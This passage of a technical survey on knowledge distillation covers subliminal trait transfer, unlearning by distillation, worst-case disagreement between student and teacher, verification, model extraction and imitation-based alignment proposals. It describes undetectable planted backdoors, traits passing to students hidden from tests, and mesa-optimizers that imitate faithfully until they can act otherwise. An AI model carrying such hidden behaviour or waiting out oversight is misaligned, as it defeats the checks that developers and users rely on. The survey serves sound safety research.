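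Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students on 10,000 number sequences and found that transfer of the teacher's preference first rose with LoRA rank and then fell. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Full fine-tuning transferred nothing. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers when it was tested with the same prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent when it was tested with no prompt, not far above the 9 percent of an untrained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, and found that transfer occurred with the Adam training algorithm but not with plain gradient descent.

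*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., November 2026) attributed the rise and fall in transfer to the choice of learning rate. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. But full fine-tuning did transfer the preference when the student had far more data, and so did plain gradient descent. Penalties on large weights also made high-rank students acquire a preference that they otherwise barely showed.

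Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used 100,000 sequences for each teacher and tested students by having them interpret the prompts for an image generator. Fully fine-tuned students raised the share of cat pictures by 21 percentage points, and LoRA students raised it by 10. This shows that the effect occurs without LoRA, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so it does not show that full fine-tuning transfers more.

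The results suggest that low rank strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. The failures under full fine-tuning came from experiments with less data, though the studies also differ in their models and measures. Feng and colleagues suspect a bias towards simplicity. For a student with few ways to change, a slightly stronger preference for cats may be the easiest way to match thousands of slightly unusual number sequences, while a less restricted student can fit the numbers directly. New sequences strengthened the effect and repeating old ones did not, which fits this explanation.

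In these experiments, regularisation increased unintended changes in the student, although a developer might expect it to limit them. Early stopping is also a form of regularisation, but the experiments measured only final checkpoints, so they do not show whether it strengthens or weakens the transfer.

### Capabilities that stay behind

Sometimes a developer wants a student to lack a dangerous capability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. Unlearning methods train a model to lose such a capability, but a little further training often brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues investigated whether imitation could remove a capability more thoroughly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025).

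Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a second, the teacher, on English alone. Two students then learned to match the teacher's outputs on text in both languages. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both reached a divergence from the teacher close to zero, so judging by their outputs, neither seemed to know Korean. The researchers then trained all the models on Korean text for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual weights learned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The same happened with arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

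The result also held, though less perfectly, when an unlearning method had suppressed a capability the teacher once had. A fresh student of such a teacher copied the useful behaviour and was much slower to regain the suppressed skill. How well this worked depended on the teacher. In arithmetic, one unlearning method also removed much of the teacher's ability to add and subtract, and that teacher's student was less resistant than the others.

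Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace. A larger $\alpha$ made the capability harder to recover but required more training to restore the model's other capabilities. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent as much compute. On a larger pretrained model, with much less distillation, general knowledge scores fell by almost 5 percent.

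### Predicting what a student will inherit

A developer who knows only how well a student matches its teacher on sampled contexts cannot predict these outcomes. In the digit experiment, two kinds of student had nearly identical imitation losses, but one read 55 percent of digits correctly and the other 10 percent. In the Korean experiment, two students gave almost the same outputs as their teacher but differed in how fast they could learn a language. The students' starting weights explain much of these differences. A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher did tends to repeat part of the teacher's change, including parts that the sampled contexts do not seem to show. A student that starts from another trained model can keep abilities that its teacher never had. A student that starts from random weights learns only what the teacher's outputs convey.

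Knowing the starting weights is not enough to predict which traits transfer. Fully fine-tuned students with the right starting weights mostly failed to acquire the love of cats from 25,800 sequences. Students also acquire traits that their teachers did not have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained in probability, and in 75 percent of 900 cases some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could make its student favour green. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a teacher that hated cats acquired its focus on cats but not its dislike of them, naming the cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, almost as often as students of a teacher that loved cats.

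Training data can contain a trait that the student doesn't show. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt under which the original model would best predict a set of number sequences. In their main experiment, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the teacher's favourite animal. The search also worked on data from which students had learned no preference. Some of those students acquired one when the researchers trained only the part of the model that represents individual tokens. A developer can run this search before training, but it can find only traits that a short prompt can describe.

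Tests for a particular trait after training need varied questions and the system prompts that the student will be used with. When asked to name a favourite animal in one word, many of the students that Feng and colleagues tested answered "Qwen", the name of their model family, but they mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

A developer can find contexts where the training data did not determine the student's behaviour by training several students with different random seeds and comparing them on unlabelled contexts from actual use. Where the students disagree, at least one must disagree with the teacher, so those are good contexts for the teacher to label next. Agreement among the students is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same misleading cue, such as braking when a dashboard light comes on. The developer therefore also needs teacher labels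 on a random sample of the contexts where the students agree.

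## Rare inputs and worst-case guarantees

The argument's last premise is mathematically false. A small average disagreement does not rule out serious disagreement on some inputs, because an average can be tiny while one of its terms is large. How much this matters depends on how much harm a rare disagreement would do and whether anyone is searching for one. Stronger guarantees exist, but so far they cover only small networks or rely on assumptions that a distilled student rarely meets.

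### Average and maximum disagreement

The average disagreement, $\bar d = \sum_x p(x)\,d(x)$, weights the probability of a disagreement on each context, $d(x)$, by how often that context occurs. No term of this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total, which gives

$$d(x) \le \frac{\bar d}{p(x)}$$

If the average disagreement is 1 in 10,000, a context that makes up one use in a hundred can have a disagreement of at most 1 percent. For a context that comes up once in a billion uses, the bound is 100,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To rule out that disagreement is certain in that context, the developer would have to show that the average is below one in a billion. By the rule of three, that takes about three billion contexts without a disagreement.

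Averages also count all disagreements equally. Suppose two students each handle 100 million requests. Student A disagrees with the teacher once in 10,000 requests, and each disagreement costs $1 to fix, except for one kind that occurs once in 100 million requests and costs $10 million. Student B disagrees once in 100 requests, always at a cost of $1. The expected cost is about $10 million for A and $1 million for B, yet a test set of 10,000 requests would show about one disagreement for A and 100 for B.

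If a developer can recognise in advance the contexts where a mistake would be serious, they can collect a separate test set of them, and the usual bounds then apply to that set. This doesn't help with serious mistakes in contexts that nobody thought of.

### When someone searches for disagreements

An attacker who chooses the inputs can exploit even rare disagreements between student and teacher. If a student with a perfect score on 10,000 contexts has the highest disagreement rate that the score allows, an attacker who tries another 10,000 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding a disagreement. The attacker can then use it repeatedly. A directed search is usually much faster than random trials.

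Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, ran such a search on small image classifiers. They call an image an adversarial disagreement example if the teacher and student classify it the same way but classify a slightly altered version differently. In one case, both networks classified a handwritten digit as a 3. After a small change to the pixels, the teacher still classified it as a 3, but the student classified it as an 8.

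The researchers made the teachers robust by training them on images altered to mislead them. They then distilled a student in the standard way and measured the share of test images on which the two networks agreed and a 50-step search found no disagreement nearby. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, this share was 96.3 percent when each pixel could change by up to 0.025, 90.2 percent at 0.1, and 68.7 percent at 0.2. On CIFAR-10, it was 60 percent at 4/255 and 42 percent at 8/255, which is about 3 percent of the brightness range.

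These figures also count images on which the networks disagreed before any change. That matters most on CIFAR-10, where the teacher was only 63 percent accurate. But the number of such images is the same however large the change, so the search alone accounts for the decline.

None of the recent studies repeats this measurement on large models, but work on robustness gives indirect evidence. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, even the most robust teachers can produce students with poor robustness. A student that matched a robust teacher on all slightly altered images would also be robust, so these students must differ from their teachers on many such images. The paper also measures how far a student's accuracy under attack falls between its best checkpoint and its last. Early stopping can limit this loss if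 the developer selects the checkpoint by its accuracy under attack.

### Training on the disagreements found

Searching for inputs on which the student and teacher disagree can also improve the student. For each training image, Lamb and colleagues looked for the small change that most increased the divergence between teacher and student, then trained the student to match the teacher on the altered image. Earlier methods altered only the student's input and compared its output with the teacher's output on the original image. That encourages the student to be robust, but it trains the student to differ from the teacher wherever the change would also alter the teacher's output.

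On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2, the new method raised the share of images without a known disagreement from 68.7 to 91.1 percent. Its student had a test accuracy of 97.14 percent, compared with 97.41 percent for the standard student. Lamb and colleagues used early stopping on test accuracy for both students. A developer who also used test accuracy to choose between them would have kept the standard student, which was less faithful.

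A search that finds nothing proves nothing about the disagreements it missed. Its result even depends on how long it runs. On three clothing images, changing the number of search steps changed which of two students appeared closer to the teacher. Lamb and colleagues therefore also computed proven upper limits on the difference between the networks' probabilities. The true maximum lies between the largest difference that the search found and the proven limit:

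| Data and largest pixel change | Standard student, found | Standard student, proven limit | New method, found | New method, proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The figures are averages over test images. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a limit near 1 rules out almost nothing. The limits are already this loose for tiny networks. The MNIST teacher had five layers of 30 neurons, and its students had four layers of 20.

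### What queries alone can establish

A tester with black-box access can only run a model and read its outputs. If the input is 64 on/off switches and a student matches its teacher on every setting except one, a tester with no other knowledge can only try settings until the mismatch turns up. Trying them all at a billion settings per second would take about 585 years.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this student, but a dishonest developer could aim for something similar. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. Someone who receives a student from an untrusted source therefore can't establish its fidelity by testing alone.

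The theory of exact learning avoids the problem by allowing a more powerful kind of query. In the framework Angluin introduced in 1987, a learner can make membership queries, which return the correct output on one chosen input, and equivalence queries, which either confirm that a complete hypothesis is right on every input or return a counterexample. Angluin showed that a learner with both can identify any finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed number of states) exactly and efficiently.

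A neural teacher can answer membership queries, since the developer only has to run it. Nobody can run it to learn whether a student equals it on every input. The usual substitute is to compare the hypothesis with the teacher on random inputs and treat any disagreement as the counterexample. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest disagreement rate the developer will tolerate and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of error. A hypothesis with a rate above $\epsilon$ passes $m$ random comparisons with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}$. For the $i$-th hypothesis the developer draws

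$$m_i = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

fresh inputs, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting it below $\delta/2^i$. These chances add up to at most $\delta$ over any number of hypotheses. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first check takes about 3,700 inputs and the tenth about 9,900.

An equivalence query guarantees that the accepted hypothesis is correct on every input. If random samples replace these queries, the hypothesis is only probably correct on most inputs from the sampled distribution. A held-out set in distillation serves the same purpose as the random samples, so it can support only this weaker guarantee.

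### Proving that two networks agree

Formal verification can answer a real equivalence query over a limited region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts a test, which checks one input, with a formal proof, which covers every input in a specified region. For two networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ and a region $X$, the proof may show that their outputs differ by less than a tolerance, $\|f_1(x)-f_2(x)\| < \epsilon$ for all $x$ in $X$, or that their highest-scoring outputs match throughout $X$.

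The difficulty comes from the networks' nonlinear units. A ReLU, the most common kind in this research, passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but $n$ units have up to $2^n$ patterns. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always make the same first choice is coNP-complete. Every known algorithm for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the networks.

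Practical tools avoid checking every pattern by computing ranges that are guaranteed to contain each unit's value. If these ranges are too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again. Tracking the difference between teacher and student directly can give a much tighter limit than computing their ranges separately. Suppose the teacher outputs $x$ and the student outputs $0.99x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Separate ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.99 allow a difference of up to 1, while tracking the difference itself, $0.01x$, limits it to 0.01. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the extreme case of two identical networks, where tracking the difference proves it is exactly zero but separate ranges accumulate error.

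This trick works best when the networks have similar weights, as when a developer prunes a trained network by deleting some of its units. Teuber and colleagues mention student–teacher training as an application of equivalence checking, but caution that larger weight differences may reduce the speedup. A student trained from random weights, often with a different number of layers, has little of this similarity to its teacher.

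Their largest networks had three layers of 1,024 neurons and classified handwritten digits. The proofs covered small changes to given images. Teuber and colleagues write that it is typically impossible to prove that the original and pruned networks make the same first choice across large parts of the input space, because pruning always changes some behaviour. They propose requiring a match only where the original network is confident. On small networks for classifying particle jets, their tool proved this property in 77 cases and a leading general-purpose tool in 18. For three of the networks, however, both tools could prove it only for inputs on which the original network's confidence was at least 99.99999 percent.

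*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) tested somewhat larger networks, comparing image classifiers that had five layers of 2,048 neurons with pruned versions of them. Its method can certify that the outputs stay close on a stated share of a region of inputs, such as 99.99 percent. The region can then be larger than if the guarantee had to cover every input. With 5 percent pruning, relaxing the guarantee in this way increased the region's radius from 0.31 to 0.37. The share is calculated under an assumed distribution of inputs, such as a uniform one over the region, so it may differ from the share of real uses in which the outputs stay close. The certificate also doesn't identify the remaining 0.01 percent of inputs, which an attacker might find.

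Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call proofs that relate several runs of a network "much underexplored". Their 817 test problems involve aircraft collision avoidance, digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The problems concern how one network responds to pairs of similar inputs, not how two networks respond to the same input.

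For large language models, equivalence checking usually has a narrower purpose. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether implementations of a model in different software frameworks compute the same thing, and related work does the same for training distributed across many machines. Neither addresses a student whose weights differ from its teacher's.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved that part of a language model agrees with a short reference program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The model is the size of GPT-2, an early model with about 100 million parameters, and the part decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double mark. To make the proof possible, Somani changed the model's architecture and replaced some of its learned components with small programs. In a similar task with brackets, the extracted part gave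 exact agreement only when it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. Somani limits the claim to the modified model and the listed prompts.

### Recovering a network from its answers

In special cases, a network's outputs contain enough information to reconstruct it. Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of one class of networks determine their architecture and weights, apart from trivial rearrangements. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Daniely and Granot showing that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be copied with functional equivalence without knowing its architecture.

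Deeper networks are harder to copy. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini and colleagues obtained exact copies in an idealised setting with infinitely precise arithmetic, and approximate copies on real computers. In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons. Across 73 percent of the input space, the copy's relative error was at most 0.036 percent. They assumed that the network had a known, fully connected ReLU architecture and that they could choose any input and see complete, precise numerical outputs.

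*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports recovering networks 16 neurons wide, with four and six hidden layers, from their top choices alone. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 random noise inputs, although the networks had learned to classify digits and clothing. This figure is again an average over a sampled distribution.

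These results show that chosen queries can identify some networks almost completely. They offer little to a developer distilling a model, because the recovered copy is as large as the original and therefore saves no computation.

### Imitators that ask when uncertain

Because the student will meet unfamiliar contexts, another approach lets it hand them to the teacher. DAgger also queries the teacher, but only during training. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator can query the teacher at any time, and training never formally ends.

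The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the teacher, each weighted by how well it has predicted the teacher's past actions. At each step it does the following:

1. Select the models with enough weight to take seriously. A setting $\alpha$ controls how many qualify.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
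4. Use the probability left over to ask the teacher, and let the teacher choose the action.

For example, one model of a driver might give braking a probability of 0.9 and steering 0.1, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it brakes on its own 60 percent of the time, steers on its own 10 percent of the time, and asks in the other 30 percent.

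If the true teacher is among the selected models, the imitator acting alone never gives an action more probability than the teacher would. An action's total probability, including the steps on which the teacher chooses, is at most $1+\theta$ times the teacher's, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking. An action that the teacher would never take therefore has a probability of zero. If the first model in the example is the true teacher, the total probability of steering is $0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.13$, or 1.3 times the teacher's 0.1.

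Cohen and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole histories. They can bound the probability of an event when the imitator acts, if the event would have been unlikely with the teacher acting throughout. Meanwhile, the probability that the imitator queries the teacher tends to zero. These results don't require the environment to repeat or reset. In a toy example, an imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients, starting from about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it queried the teacher about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

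The central assumption is that the true teacher belongs to a known, countable class of models. In theory the class can be very broad, such as all programs that run in linear time, with more initial weight on shorter programs. No one can search such a class in practice, and a class small enough to search will probably exclude a human or a large neural network. When a student has fewer parameters than its teacher, the class of models it can represent normally excludes the teacher.

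If the assumption is false, the protection can fail without warning. For example, if the teacher would never steer in some context, but every model on the list assigns steering a probability of at least 0.1, the imitator steers at least 10 percent of the time without asking. Even when the assumption holds, the developer must choose $\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues advise setting it a few orders of magnitude below the true teacher's initial weight, which the developer can only estimate. A lower $\alpha$ is safer but makes the imitator ask more often.

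### Alignment proposals that depend on distillation

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe include an imitation step. In Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from several copies of an AI assistant, each working on part of the problem. This team is slow and expensive, so the developer trains a new assistant to imitate its answers. Copies of the new assistant then help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that if the first assistant is trustworthy and each cycle preserves this, the final, much more capable assistant will be trustworthy too.

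Each distillation step therefore has to preserve the team's good behaviour, including in contexts that the training sample missed. Small failure rates can also grow quickly over successive steps. Suppose each new assistant departs from the team it imitates on 3 in 10,000 questions, the team consults its assistants 100 times per answer, and one bad reply spoils the answer. The first assistant then fails on 0.03 percent of questions, the team that uses it on about 3 percent, and a team built on an imitation of that team on about 95 percent. Taking a vote among several copies of an assistant would correct independent mistakes, but copies of one student share most of their mistakes.

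In a 2018 essay on worst-case performance, Christiano argued that good average performance on the training distribution isn't enough for powerful systems, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. He discussed adversarial training, verification and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as possible remedies. His standard is weaker than faithful imitation everywhere, since it allows mistakes on unfamiliar inputs as long as none is catastrophic. This might be easier to check than equivalence with a teacher, but a developer would need a definition of "catastrophic" precise enough to use in a search or proof.

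In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen and colleagues propose having the imitator ask for help to limit a related danger from mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that pursue goals of their own. Such a model could imitate the teacher well until it had a chance to do something else. If the imitator also considered the true teacher a plausible model, the two models would disagree at that moment and the imitator would probably ask for help. Cohen and colleagues caution that eliminating mesa-optimizers in practice may still be hard. Using the method in iterated amplification would require more caution as the number of cycles grows, and after enough cycles the team being imitated may be too complex for any class of models that a computer could search.

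### The case for average-case imitation

Many uses of distillation don't need a worst-case guarantee. Li and colleagues, who developed SimCert, call the requirement "overly stringent" for practical applications, because a single bad input makes certification fail, however rare it is. In their example, one compressed network deviates from the original on 0.5 percent of inputs and another on 10 percent. Both fail the strict test, which hides a difference that matters when assessing risk. Rejecting an efficient model over a negligible chance of failure also means losing the benefits of its efficiency.

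This view is persuasive when each error costs little and the developer can detect and correct errors. If disagreements cost a dollar on average and happen once in 1,000 uses, they add a tenth of a cent to the average cost of a use. A student that saves a cent per use in computing costs is then worth using, even if someone could construct an input on which it fails.

Monitoring strengthens the case, because the developer can run the teacher on a random sample of real uses and compare its outputs with the student's. With a million uses a day and a 1 percent sample, a new kind of failure that affects one use in 1,000 would appear about ten times in the first day's comparisons. The sample also reflects any change in the contexts, unlike a fixed test set.

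The same monitoring would almost never catch a failure that affects one use in 100 million. Such a failure would happen about once every 100 days, but the sample would include one only about every 27 years. If it could cause serious harm, the developer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting the disagreement, such as requiring a person to approve large payments or setting a fixed limit on a robot's speed.
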